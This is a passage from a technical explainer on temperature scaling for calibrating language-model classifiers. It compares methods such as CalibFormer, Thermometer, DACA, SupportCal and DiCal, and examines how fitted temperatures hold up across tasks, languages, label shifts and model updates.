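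The first of its two fitting schemes predicts the label of each worked example using the examples before it. The model predicts the first label with no examples, the second with one, and so on. The scheme then chooses the *T* that minimises the NLL of these predictions. This doesn't leak any labels, because each label comes after the text used to predict it. An open-weight model can produce all the predictions in one run over the prompt, but an interface that returns no probabilities for the prompt needs a separate call for each example.

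The early predictions in this scheme are made with almost no examples and may be less accurate than the final one. The second scheme avoids this imbalance by predicting every worked example from a random selection of about half of the others. It fits *T* in the same way. Both schemes fit a new temperature for every query.

The Gemini prompts contained 5, 6 or 8 worked examples, and the paper's follow-up comparisons on the open-weight models used 5 to 15. For most tasks, the open-weight results are averages over 10 runs of 300 queries each, and the Gemini results are averages over 5 runs of 200. The table gives the average smooth ECE with randomly chosen examples. CalibFormer, in the last column, is the paper's own method.

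| Model | Unscaled | First scheme | Second scheme | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (4 tasks) | 12.2% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

Fitting the temperature on a handful of labels removed about two thirds of the calibration error of the two worst-calibrated models. This is a larger reduction than one would expect given the sampling error of any single *T*. With ten labels, the temperature for one query may well be off by a factor of two. But the ECE measures calibration over groups of queries, so temperatures that are too high for some queries partly offset those that are too low for others.

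Choosing worked examples that resemble the query gave similar results. For Phi-4-mini, this raised accuracy from 59.0% to 69.8% and lowered the ECE before scaling to 18.3%. The first scheme then reduced the ECE to 8.4%. For Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced the ECE from 8.3% to 6.6%.

Some of the remaining error is probably measurement noise. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated model would have a smooth ECE of about 2% to 4% on 300 queries, depending on how widely its confidences are spread. An average of 7.3% is clearly above that range, but 4.9% is close to it.

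The Brier scores are less favourable. Scaling improved them for Phi-4-mini (from 0.646 to 0.575 with the first scheme) and Gemma (from 0.406 to 0.372), but worsened them for Qwen (from 0.308 to 0.321) and Gemini (from 0.246 to 0.261), although the ECE fell for both of these models. Errors in *T* don't cancel in the Brier score because it penalises each prediction separately. Giving every query its own temperature also changes which queries have the highest confidence, even with two labels.

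A model can also have a low ECE and still classify poorly. When Phi-4-mini sorted prompts into 15 safety categories, it was right only 26% of the time. The first scheme cut its ECE from 46.5% to 8.1%, but its Brier score was still 0.887, only slightly better than the 0.933 it would get by giving all 15 labels equal probability.

### A calibrator trained on other tasks

CalibFormer is a small neural network with 0.61 million parameters, trained on other models and tasks to interpret the worked examples in a prompt. It processes the examples one at a time, and its input for each is five numbers, not the text. Two are the language model's highest and second-highest label probabilities. The other three are whether the model got the previous example right, the probability it gave to that example's true label, and the squared error of that probability.

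The paper trained CalibFormer on predictions by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on ten other classification tasks. The training target was whether each prediction was right. The loss excluded the first five examples, so that CalibFormer had to use the evidence in the prompt. For more variety, the paper randomly flattened some of the models' probabilities and replaced some of the true labels with simulated ones.

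For a new query, CalibFormer outputs the probability that the answer is right. A search then finds the temperature that gives the top label this probability. This reverses the usual order, in which we fit the temperature first and compute the confidence from it.

On the three open-weight models, CalibFormer had a lower ECE than every alternative in 85% of cases. It also improved the average Brier score of all four models, including the two whose scores temperature scaling had worsened. But it was not always better than scaling. When Phi-4-mini had to decide whether to call a tool, CalibFormer's ECE was 13.1% with random examples, compared with 11.6% and 11.4% for the two temperature schemes.

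Most of CalibFormer's advantage seems to come from the training data, and little from the network's design. Across the three open-weight models and both ways of choosing examples, its average ECE was 5.4%, compared with 5.7% for logistic regression on seven summary numbers from the same prompts. A version of CalibFormer trained to output a temperature did worse, at 7.5%.

The comparison also gave temperature scaling only the few labelled examples in the current prompt, while CalibFormer had learned from 30 combinations of model and task. The results don't show how CalibFormer would compare with a temperature fitted once on several hundred labelled examples, as in Hu's experiment. With that many labels, a single temperature is simpler than CalibFormer and has far less sampling error than one fitted on a few examples.

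### When scaling makes calibration worse

Qwen3.5-9B was already well calibrated at detecting product-review sentences about things that did not happen, such as "I wish I had bought the larger size". With random worked examples, its ECE on this task rose from 4.9% to 7.0% under the first scheme and 7.2% under the second. On medical questions, it rose from 6.0% to 6.7% and 6.6%, respectively. The increase on the review sentences is too large to be chance, since the ECE typically varied by only about one point between the ten runs. CalibFormer raised the ECE on the review sentences less, to 5.4%.

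Very small samples probably explain much of this. If the model labels every worked example correctly, the best *T* is zero, as it is for any validation split the model labels perfectly. The paper's search goes no lower than 0.01, but that value still gives nearly every query a confidence of almost 1. A model with 90% accuracy labels ten out of ten examples correctly in 35% of prompts.

Even without perfect scores, a well-calibrated model has little to gain. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola. If the true value is β*, leaving the model alone (β = 1) costs *V*(1 − β*)²/2, while fitting costs 1/(2*n*) on average. Fitting therefore helps, on average, only if

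$$|1-\beta^*| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{nV}}$$

A fitted temperature is therefore better on average than none only if the true β is more than one standard error away from 1. Suppose a two-label model has a confidence of 0.918 on every item and is right 90% of the time. The correct *T* is 1.1, and fitting it needs about 230 labels to improve on no scaling on average. The film review model is much more overconfident, so it needs only a handful of labels, provided they include at least one mistake. When 1 is well inside the bootstrap interval for *T*, leaving the model unscaled is reasonable.

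Temperature scaling can make calibration worse even when the temperature is fitted on many labeled examples. Desai and Durrett also trained BERT and RoBERTa with label smoothing, which sets the target for the true label at 90% and spreads the other 10% over the remaining labels. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of these models on all three tasks, for example from 8.8% to 11.4% for RoBERTa on the story task, despite about 10,000 validation examples. They don't explain the increase, which is far too large to come from sampling error with that many examples.

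When Khan and Misri used one temperature for all question types, Laya's overall ECE rose from 7.3% to 17.3%. Questions with 11 or more options needed a much higher temperature than those with three to five, so the shared value of 2.43 made the second, larger group badly underconfident.

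## Does a temperature fitted on one task work on another?

A temperature fitted on one task can improve calibration on another, but it can also do more harm than leaving the model alone. The best *T* depends on how accurate the model is at a given logit gap, and the same gap can go with very different accuracies on two tasks. With two labels, a constant gap *g* and an accuracy *a*, the best temperature is

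$$T = \frac{g}{\log\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

For the film reviews, with a gap of 4 and an accuracy of 80%, this gives a temperature of 2.89. Suppose the same model also classifies each review as being about a film or a series. The gap is again 4, but this task is easier, and the model is right 95% of the time.

| *T* on the film-or-series task | Confidence | Distance from accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
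| 1 (unscaled) | 0.982 | 3 points | 0.218 |
| 1.36 (best for this task) | 0.950 | 0 points | 0.199 |
| 2.89 (from the first task) | 0.800 | 15 points | 0.292 |

Using the original task's temperature on the other task increases the error from 3 points to 15. Using the other task's temperature, *T* = 1.36, on the original task does no harm. It gives a confidence of 0.95, which is 15 points too high, compared with 18 points without scaling.

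The NLL is convex in β = 1/*T*, so any temperature between 1 and the new task's best value lowers it, as do some temperatures beyond that value. On the film-or-series task, every temperature between 1 and about 1.87 lowers the NLL, and any higher temperature raises it. A temperature fitted on another task always raises the NLL if it is above 1 and the new task's best value is below 1, or the reverse.

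### A temperature from general instructions

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* reports an example of each outcome. It tested four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four-option questions about science, medicine and other exam subjects. For each model, it fitted one temperature on questions from the same collection and another on Alpaca, a general set of 52,002 instructions with free-text answers.

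| Model | ECE, unscaled | *T* from matched questions | ECE | *T* from Alpaca | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 17.8% | 2.18 | 2.2% | 0.53 | 25.1% |
| Vicuna | 5.8% | 1.42 | 2.9% | 0.85 | 9.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 11.2% | 1.98 | 5.9% | 1.48 | 6.1% |
| Mistral | 33.5% | 6.44 | 5.6% | 2.00 | 27.4% |

For Llama and Vicuna, the temperature fitted on Alpaca was below 1, but the questions needed one above 1, so it made overconfident models more confident. For OLMo, it was between 1 and the matched temperature and worked almost as well as the matched one. For Mistral, it was also in the right direction but much too low, so most of the error remained.

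This was a harsh test because the answer format changed along with the subject. The paper fitted both temperatures by minimising the NLL, but it doesn't explain how it computed that loss from Alpaca's free-text answers. It mentions a multiple-choice version of Alpaca in which the right answer was always A and the wrong ones were trivial. A model would get nearly all of those right, which pushes *T* down. If the fit instead used the model's predictions of each word in the answer, *T* would correct its confidence in words rather than in answers. Either could explain the values below 1.

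The paper concludes that changing the model is better than looking for one universal temperature. Its method, CALM, fine-tunes the model with a loss that gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and shift. At the same time, CALM adjusts these multipliers and shifts to raise the entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs, which don't need labels. A combined update keeps the higher entropy from undoing what the model learns from the labelled training data.

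After training on Alpaca, CALM had an ECE of 10.5% for Llama, 3.8% for Vicuna, 8.8% for OLMo and 8.2% for Mistral. These errors are lower than those from a temperature fitted on Alpaca for every model except OLMo. But unlike temperature scaling, CALM can change a model's answers. Accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% for Mistral and from 66.8% to 64.5% for Llama, while it changed by less than a point for Vicuna and OLMo. The results for Mistral and Llama also varied a lot between training runs. Over three runs, Mistral's mean ECE was 14.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points.

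CALM's learning rates were chosen for each model to give the lowest ECE while keeping at least 80% of the model's original accuracy. The ECE values the paper lists for the chosen settings are the same as those in its main results, so the choice seems to have used labelled multiple-choice questions. A temperature can be fitted directly on such questions. This gave a lower ECE than CALM for all four models, left accuracy unchanged, and took less than a minute, compared with about two hours of training on one GPU for CALM.

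### A temperature from similar tasks

Temperatures transfer much better between tasks with the same format. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, tested this on two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and 23 varied language tasks from BIG-bench. For each task, they fitted one temperature on all the other tasks in the same collection and applied it to that task. The table gives the average ECE over the tasks. Thermometer, their own method, predicts a separate temperature for each new task.

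| Model and tasks | Unscaled | One *T* from the other tasks | Thermometer | *T* from the task's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, MMLU | 26.0% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 23.3% | 8.7% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 18.1% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 19.2% | 12.1% | 7.8% | 4.3% |

A single temperature fitted on the other tasks removed between 37% and 63% of the calibration error. Both models were strongly overconfident on average, so a temperature well above 1 moved confidence in the right direction for most tasks. This might work less well for a model that is overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others.

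The last column is a lower limit on the error, because Shen and colleagues fitted that temperature on the test task's own labels. Much of the remaining error is probably noise, since some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions and small samples raise the ECE. Even so, the pooled temperature clearly gives a higher error than the best possible temperature does, by roughly 3 to 8 points.

### Predicting a temperature without labels

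Thermometer tries to close that gap using only unlabelled questions from the new task. Before a language model computes its logits, it turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called the final hidden state. Thermometer feeds this list into a small neural network that outputs one positive number. The temperature for the task is the average of these numbers over its *N* questions:

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi\bigl(\phi(x_n)\bigr)$$

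Here φ(*x*) is the hidden state for question *x*, and ψ is the small network. Training needs labelled questions from many tasks, but it leaves the language model unchanged. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one of the training tasks at random and draw a batch of its questions, for example 128.
2. Run the small network on their hidden states and average the outputs to get a temperature.
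3. Compute the NLL of the true answers at that temperature.
4. Adjust the small network to lower this loss, with a mild penalty that discourages extreme temperatures.

The network's input doesn't include the correct answers, so it can't measure accuracy on a new task. It can only learn that certain kinds of questions, such as those about law, tend to need a higher temperature than others. This should work best when the new task resembles some of the training tasks.

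The results fit that expectation. On MMLU, where the other 56 subjects all consist of exam questions, Thermometer lowered Llama's ECE on all 57 subjects and came close to the ECE of a temperature fitted on the task's own labels. On the more varied BIG-bench tasks, it did no better for Llama than the single pooled temperature (an ECE of 9.0% versus 8.7%). For FLAN-T5-XL, however, it had a lower ECE than the pooled temperature on 20 of the 23 tasks, so variety alone doesn't explain Llama's result.

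Shen and colleagues trained Thermometer on 5, 10, 25 or 56 MMLU subjects. Calibration improved sharply from 5 to 10 subjects, then more slowly up to 56. A purely linear network did worse, with an ECE of 10.2% compared with 7.8%. Using a separate temperature for each question was also slightly worse than using their average over the task.

A Thermometer network trained on BIG-bench also improved calibration on MMLU, and vice versa. The temperatures that Thermometer predicted for Llama 2 Chat 7B also improved the calibration of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models in the same family.

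On MMLU, Thermometer beat a temperature fitted on fewer than about 30 labels from the task itself. With more labels, ordinary temperature scaling was at least as good. Thermometer is therefore most useful to someone who serves many small tasks and can't label data for each one.

The method needs the model's hidden states, which most commercial interfaces don't return, so it requires an open-weight model. It also needs a batch of questions from the new task to set a stable temperature, though the error from a small batch shrinks quickly as more questions arrive. Running it adds only about 0.5% to the model's computing time. The paper defines the softmax over the whole vocabulary, so anyone who uses label probabilities should train the network on those instead.

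Similar methods differ mainly in what they use to predict the temperature. Shen and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Yu and others for image models, which fits a temperature on each training data set and then fits a linear regression to predict these temperatures. The more recent CalibFormer, described earlier, uses the model's record on the labelled examples in the prompt and needs no hidden states.

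### Misspelled and degraded inputs

A task's inputs can also get worse while its labels stay the same. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues studied this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), before large language models were common. They fitted temperatures on clean data, then tested the classifiers on increasingly altered inputs, such as blurred images. The classifiers were well calibrated on clean and slightly altered inputs, but calibration deteriorated under stronger changes. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave better calibration under those changes.

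This pattern follows from the formula at the start of the section. If blur lowers accuracy while the logit gaps stay about the same, the old temperature is too low. If the gaps shrink along with accuracy, the old temperature may still be right.

The second case seems to apply to ordinary spelling mistakes. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) dropped apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard typos in French inputs for seven tasks with two to five answer options. For each of six models, they fitted one temperature on 840 unedited inputs and applied it to 3,360 edited ones. The table gives results for the heavier edits, which changed about 5% of the words for apostrophes and 10% for accents and typos.

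| Model | *T* from original inputs | *T* refitted on edited inputs | ECE, unscaled | ECE with the original *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.22 | 1.22 | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | 24.2% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.89 | 1.81 | 16.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | 16.6% | 3.1% |

The original temperature lowered the ECE, the NLL and the Brier score of every model, and refitting would have changed it by at most about 4%. The edits reduced the models' accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points and their mean confidence by a similar 0.5 to 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the temperature still works on lightly misspelled text, but the shift was mild. Yu and colleagues protected numbers and other essential parts of each input, and they never combined the three kinds of edit as a hurried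 user might.

Correcting the spelling first helped a little more. Yu and colleagues ran the edited inputs through LanguageTool, an automatic proofreader, and then applied the temperature fitted on the original inputs. For every model and both levels of editing, the combination gave a lower NLL and Brier score than either step alone.

Differences between the seven tasks were a bigger problem than the spelling. Using one temperature per model for all seven tasks lowered the overall NLL but raised it on some tasks. Using a separate temperature for each task reversed most of these increases.

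Before scaling, Gemma 3 27B's calibration differed widely between tasks. On unedited product reviews with five possible ratings, it was right about 52% of the time and had an ECE of around 41%. On choosing the more moral of two actions, it was right 95% of the time and had an ECE of around 4%, which suggests a typical confidence of about 0.99. The shared temperature of 2.38 would lower that confidence to 0.87, making the model about 8 points underconfident on the moral choices.

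### Other languages

The same question can also require a different temperature in another language. *Beyond the Final Layer* fitted one temperature per model across all the languages in each of two data sets, one of translated exam questions in 15 languages and the other of reading questions. The table gives the average ECE.

| Model and questions | Unscaled | One *T* for all languages |
|---|---|---|
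| Aya Expanse 8B, exams | 24.4% | 15.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, reading | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading | 17.7% | 17.6% |

Aya was overconfident in every language, so a single higher temperature helped overall. Llama's calibration varied more between languages. On the exam questions, its mean confidence was 2 points below its accuracy in English, 10 points below in Italian and 19 points below in Japanese, but 2 points above in Yoruba. No single temperature can correct all of these errors. Sampling error does not explain the result, because the paper fitted the exam temperature on 15,000 examples. Temperature scaling barely helped the larger Llama 3.1 70B either, reducing its ECE from 23.5% to 22.6%.

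Some of Llama's underconfidence may come from the paper's method of measuring confidence. Mean confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese. If the probabilities of the four labels summed to one, the highest would always be at least 25%, so some probability probably went to other tokens. Rescaling the label probabilities to sum to one would raise these confidences, and one temperature might then work better across languages.

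The paper's own method, LACE, treats each language separately. It computes probabilities from the model's intermediate layers as well as the last one, then averages the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the last layer on validation data in that language. This alone lowered Llama's ECE on the exam questions to 6.0%, and adding a separate temperature for each language lowered it to 4.3%. The separate temperatures reduced Aya's ECE more, from 11.4% to 4.9%. When all of Aya's languages shared the same layers and temperature, scaling reduced its ECE only from 13.1% to 10.2%.

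Separate temperatures therefore seem worthwhile for a multilingual classifier. But the paper didn't test them on the ordinary last-layer probabilities, so it's unclear how much of LACE's benefit is possible without access to intermediate layers.

### A new prompt or more worked examples

Changing the prompt can alter both the logit gaps and the accuracy. Suppose adding eight worked examples to the film review prompt raises the model's accuracy from 80% to 90% and the logit gap from 4 to 5. The best temperature falls from 2.89 to 2.28. With the old temperature, the confidence is 0.85, which is 5 points too low. Without scaling, it would be 0.99, which is 9 points too high. The old temperature is still better than none here, but if we have kept the labelled validation examples, we can easily refit by running them through the new prompt.

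Direct tests of a temperature fitted with one prompt and used with another are hard to find, but some of the results above suggest that changing the prompt can have a large effect. Phi-4-mini became more accurate and better calibrated when its worked examples resembled the query. Adding answer options may matter even more, since Laya needed a much higher temperature for its longest lists of options than for short ones.

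### A different mix of classes

If some labels become more common or rarer, changing the temperature is the wrong correction. Suppose we fit *T* on film reviews of which half are positive, and the model is well calibrated on them. We then use it on a website where only 10% of reviews are positive. If positive reviews are written in the same way as before, and so are negative ones, the correct new probabilities are

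$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

Here *p_k* is the calibrated probability of label *k*, π_*k* is the label's share in the validation split, and π′_*k* is its share in the new data. A review with a probability of 0.80 for "positive" should get 0.31, so the predicted label changes to "negative". A review with a probability of 0.80 for "negative" should get 0.97. A temperature can't make both corrections, because it moves both confidences in the same direction and never changes the predicted label.

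The correction adds log(π′_*k*/π_*k*) to each label's tempered logit *z_k*/*T*, so we can keep the old temperature and apply this shift afterwards.

This matters in moderation because test sets often contain a far higher share of harmful texts than real traffic does. In Hu's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B flagged most of the harmless texts. With the same error rates, it would be right on 19% of all texts if 5% were harmful. With two labels, the model's confidence in its chosen label can't go below 50%, so no temperature could lower it to 19%.

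The shift requires an estimate of the new shares, which a random sample of a few hundred labelled texts from the new source can provide. The same labels can be used to refit *T*.

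## Does a temperature fitted on one model version work on the next?

A fitted temperature can become wrong when the model changes, even if the new version is more accurate. In the film review example, a logit gap of 4 and an accuracy of 80% gave a temperature of 2.89. Suppose an update raises the gap to 6 and the accuracy to 84%. The best temperature is then 3.62. With the old temperature, the confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.89, which is 5 points too high. A rule that accepts answers with a confidence above 0.85 would accept none of the answers before the update and all of them after it, including the 16% that are wrong.

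How far the best temperature moves probably depends on the kind of update.

| Change | What could move the logit gaps | What could move the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From a base model to a post-trained one | Training that favours one answer over all others | Better understanding of instructions |
| Further fine-tuning | Weight changes that sharpen the probabilities, even on unrelated tasks | Gains on the new task, forgetting on older ones |
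| A new release in the same family | New pretraining data, model size and post-training | The same changes |
| An unannounced change behind a hosted interface | Compressed weights, a new system prompt or more training | The same changes |

### From the base model to the post-trained model

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early and much-cited example, with plots showing that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before. Developers seem to have stopped publishing such plots. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the reports on major models since then, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration measurements. Users therefore have to measure for themselves how an update affects calibration.

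Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on the same exam questions. The table gives their results without the chat template, so both versions received the same prompt. The ECE covers the probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 6.6% → 11.8% |
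| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 5.7% → 8.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 4.3% → 24.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 4.0% → 11.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 6.2% → 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 10.3% → 22.3% |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration worsened by amounts ranging from 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 points for the smaller Gemma, so no standard correction turns a base model's temperature into the right one for its post-trained version.

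In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied an Anthropic model trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. They called the work a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't undo.

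A standard result about this kind of training helps to explain both the success and the warning. Training with human feedback usually maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the answer is a single label, the ideal outcome of that training is

$$\pi_k = \frac{p_k\,\exp(r_k/\lambda)}{\sum_j p_j\,\exp(r_j/\lambda)}$$

Here *p_k* is the starting model's probability for label *k*, *r_k* is the reward for that label, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward is proportional to the starting model's log-probability, so that *r_k* = *c* log *p_k*. Then π_*k* is proportional to *p_k* raised to the power 1 + *c*/λ. In this case training only sharpens the probabilities, and a temperature of 1 + *c*/λ restores them exactly (2.5 if *c*/λ = 1.5). If other factors also raise the reward for some labels, no single temperature can restore the original probabilities.

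As another sign of sharpening, Kadavath and colleagues mention that in earlier tests of gender bias, models trained with human feedback scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

### Which training steps cause the overconfidence

Post-training usually has several stages, and they don't affect calibration equally. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions after each stage of one training recipe. It was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It rose to 25.1% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and was almost unchanged, at 25.2%, after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. A temperature fitted before the preference stage would probably have been too low after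 it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise three explanations from other researchers. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models used in training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame "preference collapse", in which the model learns to ignore alternatives that could also be correct. Zhu and colleagues (2023) point to instruction tuning and synthetic training data. The jump at the preference stage fits the first two explanations, but an ECE of 14.9% before that stage suggests that imitating example answers also contributes.

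### Fitting a temperature to the base model's confidence

If the base model is well calibrated, we may be able to use its confidence in place of labels. Luo and colleagues call their version of this idea DACA, for Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment. It works as follows:

1. Run the base model and the post-trained model on the same unlabelled questions, and store the label probabilities of the first and the logits of the second.
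2. Keep only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.
3. Find the *T* that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's on those questions.
4. Use this *T* for the post-trained model from then on. The base model is no longer necessary.

Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the set *A* of questions on which the models agree:

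$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\;\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_k p_{ik}\,\log\frac{p_{ik}}{\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_k}$$

In this formula, *p* is the base model's probability and *z* is the post-trained model's logit. This is the usual NLL fit, except that the target for each question is the base model's probabilities instead of a true label with probability 1.

Disagreements between the two models cause trouble because the base model's confidence refers to its own answer. Suppose the base model classifies 100 film reviews with a confidence of 0.80 each and gets 80 right. The post-trained model has a logit gap of 4 on every review and gets 84 right. The models give the same answer on 84 reviews. On the other 16, the base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for the post-trained model's answer, but the post-trained model is right on ten of them.

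| Target for the fit | *T* | Confidence (accuracy 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 2.41 | 0.84 |
| Base model, all reviews | 4.62 | 0.70 |
| Base model, agreed reviews only | 2.89 | 0.80 |

Including the disagreements pulls the average target down to 0.70 and makes the post-trained model badly underconfident. Dropping them gives a confidence of 0.80, which is still 4 points too low because the fit copies the base model's confidence and the post-trained model has become more accurate. A model that is well calibrated over all reviews can also be poorly calibrated on the agreed ones. The shared answer is right on 74 of the 84 agreed reviews, or 88%, but the base model's confidence is 0.80.

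In the experiments, DACA often did as well as a temperature fitted on labels. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects, and on medical and maths questions.

| Model and questions | Unscaled | DACA | *T* from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, medicine | 19.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, medicine | 21.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
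| Qwen2.5 14B, maths | 32.8% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, maths | 15.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

The MMLU comparison makes DACA look somewhat better than it is. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject on a small validation split, so the temperatures from labels were noisy. The base model's probabilities are less noisy than right-or-wrong labels, which is an advantage when there are few questions. DACA can also do worse than the labelled fit, as it did for the maths model in the last row, where it left more than twice the error.

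The reference can be the base version of a different model. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference, DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. With the two worse-calibrated references, the ECE fell to 7.8% and 8.0%. DACA can therefore be used with hosted models that return log-probabilities, although a small base model's confidence seems a rough guide to a much stronger model's accuracy.

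### Getting information from the disagreements

Dropping every question on which the post-trained model and its base version disagree can waste a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical post-trained model disagreed with its base version on 29% of medical questions and 47% of maths questions. As the team added these questions back into the fit at full weight, the ECE fell until about half were included, then rose. One likely reason is that the models agree mostly on easy questions. A temperature fitted only on those may be too low for hard questions, and including some disagreements raises it.

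Their analysis also corrects the DACA paper's claim that the best *T* for a single question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. This is always true only with two options. In general, the best *T* is finite exactly when the average of the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, exceeds their plain average. Suppose the logits are 4, 3 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The models disagree, and the base model gives the post-trained model's answer less than a third of the probability. But the weighted average is 3.15 and the plain average is 2.33, so the best *T* is finite, at about 2.8.

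SupportCal keeps the questions on which the two models disagree but gives them less weight. If the base model assigns a probability of 0.40 to its own answer and 0.30 to the post-trained model's answer, the ratio is 0.75. The method multiplies this by the average of the same ratio in a few other base models. If that average is 0.60, the question gets 0.45 times the weight of one on which the models agree. Averaged over 12 models, the ECE on medical questions was 31.9% unscaled, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. On maths questions, with seven models, the ECE was 26.4%, 7.8% and 5.7%, respectively. On the sentiment of tweets, however, SupportCal only lowered the ECE to 15.1%, from 16.6% with DACA. A base model's confidence is apparently a poor guide on some classification tasks, and a user without labels would not know which ones.

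In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the DACA team's successor method, Dual-Align, later renamed DiCal. They converted the hidden state at every layer of the pre-trained and post-trained models into probabilities for the answer options. When the two models agreed on the answer, their probabilities stayed similar from layer to layer, and only the final confidence was inflated. When they disagreed, the probabilities split sharply at some intermediate layer.

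DiCal therefore adds a second target, which matters most when the models split sharply. Starting at the layer where the split grows most, it takes the logit of the predicted answer at each remaining layer, applies a softmax across those layers and computes the entropy *H* of the result. The loss for one question is

$$(1-\Delta)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)\bigr) + \Delta\,\bigl(H_{\text{post}}(T) - H_{\text{base}}\bigr)^2$$

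where Δ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the jump at that layer. The result is still a single temperature. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

| Model | Unscaled | DACA | DiCal | *T* from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Matching only the final probabilities, on all questions, left Llama's ECE at 10.3%, which supports the argument for treating questions on which the models disagree differently from the rest. It is less clear why DiCal works. Luo and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign of rigid, uniform confidence across layers, but equal logits at every layer would give the highest entropy. Some of their figures also conflict, such as the unscaled ECE of Qwen2.5 14B, which is 16.7% in one table and 23.8% in another. DiCal needs the hidden states of both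 models, so it can't calibrate a hosted model.

These methods give someone who often updates an open-weight model a quick first estimate of the new temperature, but fitting it on a few hundred labeled examples is still safer.

### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on one task can change a model's confidence on another while barely changing its accuracy. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on sequences of tasks. They chose the cutoffs for conformal prediction sets to give 90% coverage, then measured how often the sets still contained the true label after fine-tuning. Across seven kinds of task sequence, coverage with the old cutoffs fell by an average of 20.6 points, while accuracy fell by 5.4 points. In one sequence, the coverage of Llama 3 8B dropped from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy stayed within three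 points of its starting value.

The result for Pythia 1.4B is less convincing than some others. After training on film reviews, its coverage fell from 87% to 34% on a three-label task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But its accuracy on that task was 30% before fine-tuning, no better than guessing, so its probabilities meant little to begin with.

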